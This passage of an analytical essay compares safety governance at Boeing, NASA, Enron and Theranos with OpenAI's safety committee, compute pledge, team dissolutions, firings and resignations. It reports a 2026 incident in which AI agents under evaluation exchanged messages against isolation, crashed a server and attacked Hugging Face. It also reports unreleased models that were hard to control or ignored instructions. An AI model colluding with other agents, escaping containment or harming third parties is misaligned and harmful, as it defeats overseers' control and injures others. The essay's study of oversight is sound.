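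Boeing's board was therefore weak on safety from the start of the period the lawsuit covered, rather than losing a power it had once used. Later events are more useful for judging safety committees. In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed its aircraft, and in August it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. More than four years later, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight.

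A month later, a group of outside experts reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress had ordered their study in 2020, before the blowout. They found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety (Koenig, 2024). Safety training and procedures kept changing, which confused people. Employees who checked the aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation.

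Some Boeing employees check the company's aircraft on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had reorganised the management of their unit to protect them from interference. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), an expert panel thought the new arrangement was better but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who goes on furlough. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

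A new board safety committee is weak evidence that a company has become safer. Boeing's had existed for four and a half years when experts reported on the company's safety culture and procedures, and people who checked aircraft still had reason to worry about their pay. The experts were not studying the committee itself, and things might have been worse without it.

### NASA's shrinking budget

Safety budgets and staff usually shrink slowly, and NASA is one of the best-documented cases. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, a presidential commission led by former secretary of state William Rogers found that NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety at headquarters, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent 10% on its safety, which together made about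 a third of one full-time job.

NASA then rebuilt its safety offices, but in the 1990s it came under pressure to run the shuttle more cheaply. The shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA's budget had lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while the US government's discretionary spending as a whole had gained more than 25%. The board also reported that human spaceflight's share of NASA's budget fell from 48% in 1991 to 38% in 1999, and that the shuttle programme's workforce, including contractors, fell 42%, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

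A review that NASA commissioned in 1995 had encouraged the cuts. It treated the shuttle as a mature system and recommended reducing the programme's safety, reliability and quality assurance functions "without reducing safety".

These figures cover NASA or the shuttle programme as a whole, of which the safety staff were only a small part. The investigators' more specific criticism was that the safety organisation got its resources, including the money for its staff, from the shuttle programme it was supposed to check. It also could not do detailed analysis of its own. Its staff therefore had to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's engineering and arguing in meetings against people who nearly always had more information. The investigators recommended giving the safety organisation its own funding and putting it directly under headquarters' authority.

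The cuts were an early sign, beginning about ten years before the Columbia accident, but about sixty shuttle flights landed safely in between. A prediction of disaster based on the 1995 staffing figures would have looked wrong for more than seven years. The hazard that destroyed Columbia, insulating foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, had existed since the first flight in 1981, long before the cuts. But by 2003 the programme lacked a safety office strong enough to insist that somebody deal with it.

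### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger on paper than when it began. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its four members included Altman. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair. According to The Decoder, the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

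The restructuring agreements of October 2025 added protection for these powers. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains the main terms:

- The committee can require safeguards as well as halt a release.
- A contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the business gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
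- On these matters, the committee and the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business but can attend all meetings of its board and board committees.
- The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same powers. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. The duty to notify the attorney general may be the most valuable addition, because OpenAI would now break an agreement with a state if it quietly weakened the committee's written powers.

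Under the memorandum, Kolter, the committee's chair, receives whatever the business regularly shares with its own board, plus any other material on AI safety and security that the board gets. If management does not tell that board about a problem, this clause does not entitle Kolter to hear about it. The committee may have wider rights under the September 2024 resolution that defined its authority, but OpenAI has not published that document.

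The memorandum also leaves the scope of the approval right unclear. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI had to give California the contract that creates the approval right, so the state should be able to check its scope even if the public can't.

### Part-time members and missing staff

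The members of OpenAI's committee all have other work. Kolter heads a university department, and D'Angelo, who joined at the start, runs the question-and-answer company Quora. Christiano joined in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he stays out of all model evaluations and any matters concerning OpenAI.

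Part-time directors are normal, and they can do the job if they have full-time staff. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later the coalition, to which Calvin belongs, found no public evidence that the committee had any staff. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations.

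Under a support agreement made as part of OpenAI's restructuring, the business must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably requires, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the business can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. On paper, then, the safety committee could have as many staff as the Foundation's board thought it reasonably needed.

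Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has asked for staff, because OpenAI has not published the support agreement. If the committee has no staff, that is most likely because the Foundation's board did not press for any. This would not be surprising, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they would be asking.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is "not a research organization" and that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition sees this as a worrying departure from the agreements. But Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, and it makes sense to keep researchers in the business.

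A committee can also use the company's own experts. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). They know the models better than any outside adviser could, but they report to managers who also want the product to ship, which was the weakness at NASA.

Audit committees offer a better model. They usually have few staff and rely on the company's accountants, but in listed American companies they also choose the outside auditor and can by law hire their own advisers at the company's expense. OpenAI's committee could similarly keep two or three independent testing organisations under contract and have them report directly to it.

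### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more information before final review had held up models many other times. He also said there had been no pushback.

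A committee's use of its veto is evidence that it has not been hollowed out. Members of a hollowed-out committee have usually learned not to object, or management goes ahead despite their objections. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sound committee has a 60% chance of formally delaying a release in its first two years and a hollowed-out one has a 15% chance. Kolter's testimony is then four times as likely if the committee is sound, which would move an observer from even odds to 80% confidence that it is.

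Kolter testified that the committee "requested" the delays. The agreements also allow it to require them, so its power to do so may never have been tested. The dates, lengths and reasons for the delays are not public, which weakens the testimony. A company might accept a few two-day delays because they disrupt little and make the committee look powerful. A three-month delay that management had opposed would be much stronger evidence. Still, Kolter was under oath, and his answer is the best public evidence that the committee had some effective power up to the spring of 2026.

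The record since then is less clear. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had delayed parts of the development and release of a new model, Astra, while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. It held back one large training run until 28 August. This was a costly delay for safety, but the announcement does not mention the committee. The committee may have demanded the delay, or management may have decided on it alone.

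It is also unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the security problems that preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the attack. Some employees evidently see the committee as a place to take complaints, since three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired addressed their open letter to it (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

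Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks people should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Publishing a yearly count of the safety committee's requests, with the length of each delay, would be an easy place to start and would reveal few secrets.

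### The 20% pledge

At an AI company, a safety team's budget includes computing power as well as salaries. Safety researchers have to train and run large models to test methods of controlling them, and they compete with product teams for chips.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Work on the problem outside the team could also count towards the pledge, though OpenAI described the team as its main bet.

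Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also wrote publicly that month that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI has not published figures showing how much compute the team received.

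The wording of the pledge makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. The four years run until July 2027, so the company could in theory catch up at the end. The amount is also ambiguous, because the pledge could mean a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity throughout the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over four years, or 5% a year. Both amounts stay fixed as the company grows, so once OpenAI has ten times the computing power it had in July 2023, the first amount would be 2% of the total and the second 0.5%.

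In a 2024 letter to US lawmakers, OpenAI said it would keep its promise. NDTV reported that the promise was now to allocate 20% of the company's computing resources to "safety-related research" over multiple years. This is more generous in one respect, because it no longer seems to refer only to the computing resources OpenAI had in July 2023. But safety-related research covers much more than the control of superhuman systems, and might include testing a chatbot for offensive answers. Because both the amount of computing and its purpose have changed, it is almost impossible for an outsider to audit the promise.

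### Dissolved and merged safety teams

Superalignment lasted about ten months. It was one of four teams that *OpenAI Report Card* lists as dissolved in roughly two years.

| Team | Its work | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024 after both leaders left | It was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
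| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI | Dissolved in October 2024 when its leader left | Members and projects moved to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission, inside and outside | Disbanded in February 2026 | Routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes | Reportedly disbanded at the end of July 2026 | Denies disbanding it; the work has leaders who report to the head of safety |

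Of these teams, Preparedness mattered most to safety, because it judged whether a model had reached the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. Mission Alignment mattered less, because it had only a handful of people and much of its work was communication.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, which the company called streamlining. TNW followed with *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). But on 18 August a spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

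Both accounts could be true, since they agree that different people now lead the work on each kind of risk. They disagree on whether a group with separate leaders is still a team. *OpenAI Report Card* places the breakup just before the Hugging Face attack, but the Financial Times's dates put it a few weeks after.

TNW also sets out a case for the change. Warnings can pile up in a central safety team without anyone acting on them, and specialists who sit with the engineers can spot problems earlier. But no single team now sees all of a model's risks together, and the people who judge those risks may work for the managers who want to release it. The specialists report to the head of safety, which partly addresses this concern, provided that Jain, not a product manager, decides their pay and promotion. At Boeing, the experts found that pay was one way managers could still punish people who checked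 aircraft.

TNW notes that OpenAI slowed Astra in August, after the team's reported breakup. This is evidence that the company could still restrain a model without the old team, although the public doesn't know who made the decision.

Frequent reorganisation is damaging in itself, because a new leader needs time to learn which executives listen and which test results are unreliable, and longer to earn the standing to delay a launch. Dylan Scandinaro led Preparedness for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI. Kolter testified that other teams continue some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. An outsider would want to know how much of it continues and who decides when it stops.

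Published headcounts for the same period don't match. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and that only about 16 remained by August. Less than two years later, Kolter put the total for all safety work at about 200. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety work at OpenAI grew twelvefold, because Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the dangers of future systems, while Kolter included those who write rules for how models behave and those who investigate misuse.

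### Measures to track

Most of these problems would be easier to see if companies published a few numbers every year using the same definitions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for specific figures on the support it gives the committee, rather than general descriptions, so that people can track them over time.

The simplest measure is safety staff per release, which is the number of people whose main job is to test models or judge their risks, divided by the number of major releases that year. If a company goes from 200 such people and 10 releases to 240 people and 24 releases, its safety staff has grown by a fifth, but the number per release has halved from 20 to 10. That drop is a reason to ask questions, though there may be a good explanation, for instance that automated tests now do work that took people weeks, or that most of the new releases were minor updates.

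The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. The shuttle programme's workforce fell by 42% between 1993 and 2002, but because NASA flew seven missions in 1993 and five in 2002, workers per flight fell by only 19%, from about 4,300 to 3,500. The 42% figure probably describes the loss better, because much of the work of keeping a shuttle safe doesn't depend on how often it flies. AI companies are in a similar position when they use powerful models internally for months before releasing them, so they should publish the total headcount as well as the ratio.

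The useful measure of computing power is the share of the company's total for research and training in a given year that went to safety research. This avoids the fixed base of the 2023 pledge. The company should leave out the filters that check customers' conversations, which may use a lot of computing power, because their use grows automatically with sales and doesn't show outsiders how much research is being done. It should also report how much its safety teams asked for, since a team that gets 5% after asking for 6% is in a very different position from one that asked for 20%.

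Meetings per year are easy to count, but a company can pad the number with short meetings. A committee that meets twelve times for half an hour has half as much meeting time as one that meets four times for three hours. Better measures would be the hours the committee spends on each release and the number of days it has between receiving the full test results and the launch. If that gap shrinks from three weeks to two days, the committee has lost most of its ability to respond, whatever its mandate allows.

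Listed American companies must disclose how often their audit, pay and nominating committees meet. The rule does not cover safety committees, but Anthropic, which is now listed, could disclose how often its own meets with almost no extra effort.

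## Objections overruled and objectors removed

Even a well-staffed committee depends on people who will bring it bad news. How a company treats those people and their warnings is some of the best evidence about its safety governance, because each case has a date, a decision and at least two people who disagreed.

### The path of an objection

A tester at Northlight, the invented company from earlier, thinks the 1 March launch should wait. She first needs the right to object. If only department heads can file an objection, she has to persuade her manager, who may already have promised someone that date.

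Someone needs a duty to hear an employee who objects. A form that goes to both the head of safety and the board committee is harder to ignore than an email to a colleague. Including the committee matters because the head of safety may be under the same pressure as everyone else.

If the product manager rules on the objection, the person with the most to lose from a delay is judging it. Whoever decides should reply in writing, either naming the safeguard that deals with the danger or explaining why the test was misleading.

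The company should keep the objection in the tester's own words, along with the reply, the date and the name of the person who decided. If the minutes mention only "a discussion of remaining risks", nobody can tell later whether anyone objected.

Colleagues will watch closely what happens to the tester over the next year. If she loses her project or her job, the next person who finds a problem will probably keep quiet. Northlight will then record fewer objections, which could look like an improvement.

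### One override or a pattern

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a recorded objection from someone whose job is to judge safety. It may well be the right decision, because even good testers sometimes report dangers that aren't real. If every objection stopped a launch, the most cautious employee would in effect control every launch. If testers raise ten objections in a year and seven are mistaken or minor, a sensible head of safety overrules those seven, so an outsider learns little from the number of overrides alone.

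Objections are a more worrying sign if they repeatedly go unrecorded, get no reply or come shortly before the objector's removal. Removal can be as mild as a transfer to another team. A single removal may be a coincidence. If 10% of a company's staff change jobs in any year, the chance that three particular objectors all do so is one in a thousand, provided their moves are unrelated. In practice the chance is higher, because people unhappy enough to object are also more likely to leave by choice.

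A written record of overrides is mildly reassuring because it shows that people still object and that someone still records their objections. Successful objections are more reassuring, but the public rarely hears of them. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested are an exception.

### Enron's auditor and its risk analysts

Local audit teams at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, took difficult questions to a group of experts within the firm. Carl Bass, a partner in Houston, joined this group in late 1999 and soon began to dispute Enron's accounting. The team that audited Enron could overrule him and did so several times.

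Early in 2001, Enron wanted to pool four financing vehicles called the Raptors so that the surplus in two would offset the shortfall in the others. Pooling them let Enron avoid a charge of about $500 million against its profit for the quarter. Carl Bass's group of accounting experts at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, objected, but Andersen's audit team accepted the pooling. The team's memos, which congressional investigators made public in 2002, recorded the experts as agreeing.

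Andersen took Bass off Enron matters in March 2001, after Enron's chief accountant, Richard Causey, complained about him. In an email to a senior colleague that month, Bass wrote that Enron seemed to know what Andersen's experts said among themselves, and that a junior Enron employee he had never met had greeted him as the man who wouldn't let them do things. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit.

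The overrides are the weakest part of the case against Andersen, because accounting rules leave room for judgment and the firm gave the partner in charge of a client the final say. Falsely recording the experts' advice and letting a client influence who reviews its accounts are much harder to defend.

Vince Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, had a similar experience inside the company. In June 1999 he looked at a deal in which one of Andrew Fastow's partnerships would protect Enron against a fall in the value of its shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Kaminski saw that Fastow had a conflict of interest, that the terms favoured the partnership, and that the partnership might be unable to pay if Enron's share price fell, because the partnership's assets were mostly Enron shares.

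Kaminski testified in 2006 that he took these objections to Enron's chief risk officer, Rick Buy, but that the deal went ahead. Soon afterwards Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, told him that the research group would leave the risk department because people had complained that it behaved like the police. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it removed $95 million of 1999 profit connected with the deal.

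The transfer may have had a business reason, since analysts who can price complicated trades are useful to traders. But it also took Kaminski's team out of the department that reviewed deals, just after the team had objected to one. Kaminski kept his job and salary, so the transfer would not have shown up in a count of resignations or dismissals.

Outsiders learned of all this too late. Congress released Bass's emails four months after the bankruptcy, and Kaminski testified more than four years after it.

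### Theranos's laboratory directors

In the United States, a medical laboratory must have a director who is responsible for the accuracy of its tests, so one person at Theranos had the formal power to refuse to run a test. Adam Rosendorff, a pathologist, took the post in April 2013. Theranos planned to start testing the public at a Walgreens pharmacy in Palo Alto on 9 September.

At Elizabeth Holmes's trial in 2021, Rosendorff testified that he had warned her shortly before the launch that the laboratory was not ready, and had asked for more time. He said Holmes seemed nervous and replied that they could fall back on conventional machines. Conventional machines can be accurate, but Theranos had altered some of them to work with very small samples. The company went ahead with the launch on the planned date.

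Rosendorff stayed another fourteen months, arguing with managers about unreliable results, and left in November 2014. He testified that he had felt pressure to vouch for tests he did not trust. Holmes's lawyers pointed out that he had signed the reports approving those tests. A person who objects in conversation may still sign to keep the job. An inspector who read only the signed reports would have concluded that the director was satisfied.

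Theranos then gave the post to Sunil Dhawan, the dermatologist of its president, Ramesh Balwani. Dhawan met the minimum legal requirements but had no experience running a laboratory like this one. He testified that he spent five to ten hours in total on the work from November 2014 until the following summer. Lynette Sawyer, a second part-time director for some of that period, testified that she never visited the laboratory.

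After the federal inspection in late 2015, Theranos hired Kingshuk Das, a pathologist, as director. Das concluded that the company's own machines had never worked reliably, and Theranos voided between 50,000 and 60,000 test results. Das had the same title and formal powers as Dhawan. The main difference was that Das did the work, though he also had the backing of federal inspectors.

Rosendorff could have resigned from Theranos for many reasons, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to replace a full-time pathologist with a dermatologist who worked a few hours a year. The choice of successor was therefore the clearer sign, and he took over almost a year before the Wall Street Journal's report.

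### Boeing's certifying staff

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it relies on Boeing's own certifying staff. Boeing pays their salaries, but an objection from one of them can hold up an aircraft.

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its certifying staff, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the US House committee that investigated the 737 MAX. Some tension is normal when a safety check threatens a schedule, and perceiving pressure does not prove that anyone gave in to it. Fear of reporting is more serious, because managers cannot deal with pressure they don't know about.

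In its September 2020 report, the House committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes, activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the certifying staff knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

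Boeing conducted the survey before the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but the public saw the results only after both crashes.

Regulators and lawmakers then tried to protect the certifying staff. In August 2020 the FAA proposed fines of about $1.25 million, alleging among other things that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on these employees. That December, Congress passed a law allowing fines for supervisors who interfere with the staff's work. But the experts who reported in 2024 found that managers could still retaliate.

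### The India test

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new releases. Late that year, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disclosed this to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

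The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that an outside director of OpenAI learned of the test from an employee in a corridor. The director had just come out of a long board meeting at which management had not mentioned it.

The test produced a useful warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude and misbehaving, and users in other countries reported similar behaviour after Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023. The companies might have acted on the first complaint if the joint board had been watching. The test was small, Microsoft rather than OpenAI ran it, and both companies were still working out their procedures. No serious harm is known to have come from it.

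Nobody consulted the joint board in this case, so it had no decision to overrule. Bypassing a safety body is harder to detect than overruling it because it leaves no objection on file. The best chance of detecting it is to compare the dates of tests and launches with the dates of approvals, but companies rarely publish approval dates.

### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 can also be described as a series of decisions. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, compiled most of the dates below from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. The agents in the table are AI systems that work on tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing them and had meant to keep them apart.

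| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed that the agents were exchanging messages | Did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation | Advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired the server |
| 7 July | The repair was complete | Resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
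| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked its systems | Published a disclosure; it also reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible | Made this public |

OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations.

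So far, no one has come forward to say they objected and were overruled. The closest thing to a formal decision was the advice of 27 June, which favoured carrying on. The problem may therefore have begun earlier, with staff who saw something odd but did not think it worth an objection. One OpenAI employee said related incidents had been "happening for a while". People who see many small failures with no consequences can stop treating them as warnings.

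Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to argue in hindsight, especially about May, when a few strange messages could have been one oddity among many. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse because, although OpenAI had repaired the damage, the agents had crashed the server only three days earlier and the responders had known since June which evaluation was involved.

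It is not publicly known how senior the people who approved the restart were. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the messages staff noticed in May and the advice of 27 June. The restriction may have a harmless explanation, since a short period is quicker to investigate and the reviewers concentrated on the agents' behaviour. Still, it leaves OpenAI's own report as the main account of what its staff decided before the restart.

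### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their open letter to the committee followed a week later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information in breach of its policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes public posts in which Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems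 possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI's side has some merit. A critic can also break a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of criticism in the weeks before the firings, when it had easier opportunities to punish people for their opinions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post of 10 September in which Balesni, then still an employee, put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

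Yet their work connected the company to outside reviewers, and OpenAI has not said what information they mishandled. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that this detail was crucial, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. Sharing a model's design would be very different from sending a reviewer a few more pages about an attack the reviewer was investigating.

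The dismissals could discourage objections even if they were justified. In a letter to the board-level committee and two internal advisory groups, the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had recently been normal, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A finding from the committee on what the researchers had shared, with the secrets removed, would help staff know the limits. It would also show that the committee can examine a management decision about the people who supply it with information.

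### Why resignations are noisy evidence

AI researchers change jobs often. Rivals offer them very large sums, investors will fund their start-ups, and some have already earned enough from their shares to retire. A few leave over safety concerns, and many others have mixed reasons.

News that a safety researcher quit shortly before a launch is almost no evidence that a company's safety governance is being hollowed out. Roughly 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. If 15% of them leave each year (an assumed rate), that is 30 people, or two to three a month, and the chance that at least one leaves in the month before any given launch is about 92%. If governance were being hollowed out and twice as many people left, the chance would be more than 99%. The doubling would be important, but to detect it, outsiders would need yearly totals, which AI companies don't publish.

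The reasons people give for leaving vary greatly in how useful they are as evidence. In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Brew, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of several interconnected crises and of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Her complaint was less related to catastrophic risk, but anyone could check whether the advertisements had appeared. It is hard to say what evidence could confirm or refute Sharma's claims.

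Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was unusually informative because he had led the Superalignment team and knew what resources it had. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024). He also complained of a shortage of computing power, which Lawfare compared with OpenAI's public 20% pledge. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and a sceptic might think this explains his criticism, though he could have changed employers without criticising OpenAI.

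Exits are also more informative when they come from one small group. Fortune named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who in 2024 left the group at OpenAI that worked on the dangers of future AI. Losing eight of that group's 30 or so people in a few months is much less likely to be ordinary turnover than losing eight of 200, though one departure tends to prompt others among colleagues.

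Quiet departures are the hardest to interpret, because the person may have had no complaint or may have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. People who speak out also attract suspicion. After one resignation in 2026, some readers suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold, as 爱范儿 reported. The request is reasonable, because someone who gives up unvested shares to speak loses money by doing so. But wealth doesn't make a claim false, and it can free people to say what they already believed.

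### Johannes Heidecke and David Robinson

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. Gizmodo described him as the latest in a series of safety leaders to leave, starting with Leike and including Miles Brundage in October 2024 and Andrea Vallone about a year later. His exit came within days of the Hugging Face attack but before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so the attack probably wasn't the reason.

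The change to the post deserves more attention than its timing. According to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026), an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. OpenAI still had a head of safety in August, Saachi Jain, so it probably kept a separate post below the combined one. The combined role has advantages, since an executive who runs both can order researchers to fix a problem, while a head of safety may only be able to request it. But when research and safety disagree, the same person now represents both sides, and the disagreement may never be recorded as an objection unless it goes higher up.

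David Robinson left OpenAI about eleven weeks after the news about Heidecke and explained his reasons at length. In three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current safety policy and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, so he was unusually well placed to compare what the policy required with what happened before a release.

In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson called OpenAI's culture broken and argued that it was the main problem, more than any missing rule. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted safeguards as strict as those at nuclear plants.

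Robinson objected mostly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

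Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that some faults only appear when many people use a system, and that it is better to discover them early with a weaker model than later with a stronger one. This works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson objects that this is becoming less true, and the attack on Hugging Face supports his objection, since it harmed another company before OpenAI had released anything.

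The essay's central complaint is about OpenAI's habits, which outsiders can't check as they could check a claim that a named executive had ignored a particular report. The essay is still stronger evidence about the company's governance than most resignations, because Robinson wrote the safety reports and saw the process he criticised up close.

OpenAI also cancelled the launch of Astra 6.1 shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, because it found the model unreliable and prone to ignoring instructions, The Straits Times reported. This is some evidence that at least some of its safeguards work, but a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to cancel it.

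### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, the disagreement had spread well beyond a few people. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some employees thought this could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

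Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed starting to train one recent model to improve security. It also warned that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

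Two dozen sources are a small share of the thousands of people who work at the two companies, though they are a lot for a news story, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders also can't check what each of them could see. Some may have tested the models themselves, while others may have only heard about the tests.

These accounts also don't describe an override, because the employees were talking about releases that had not happened. Some of the companies' leaders publicly share the concern. Anthropic's head of alignment, whose team works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. When leaders and worried staff voice the same concern, outsiders can't tell from statements alone whether anyone is being ignored.

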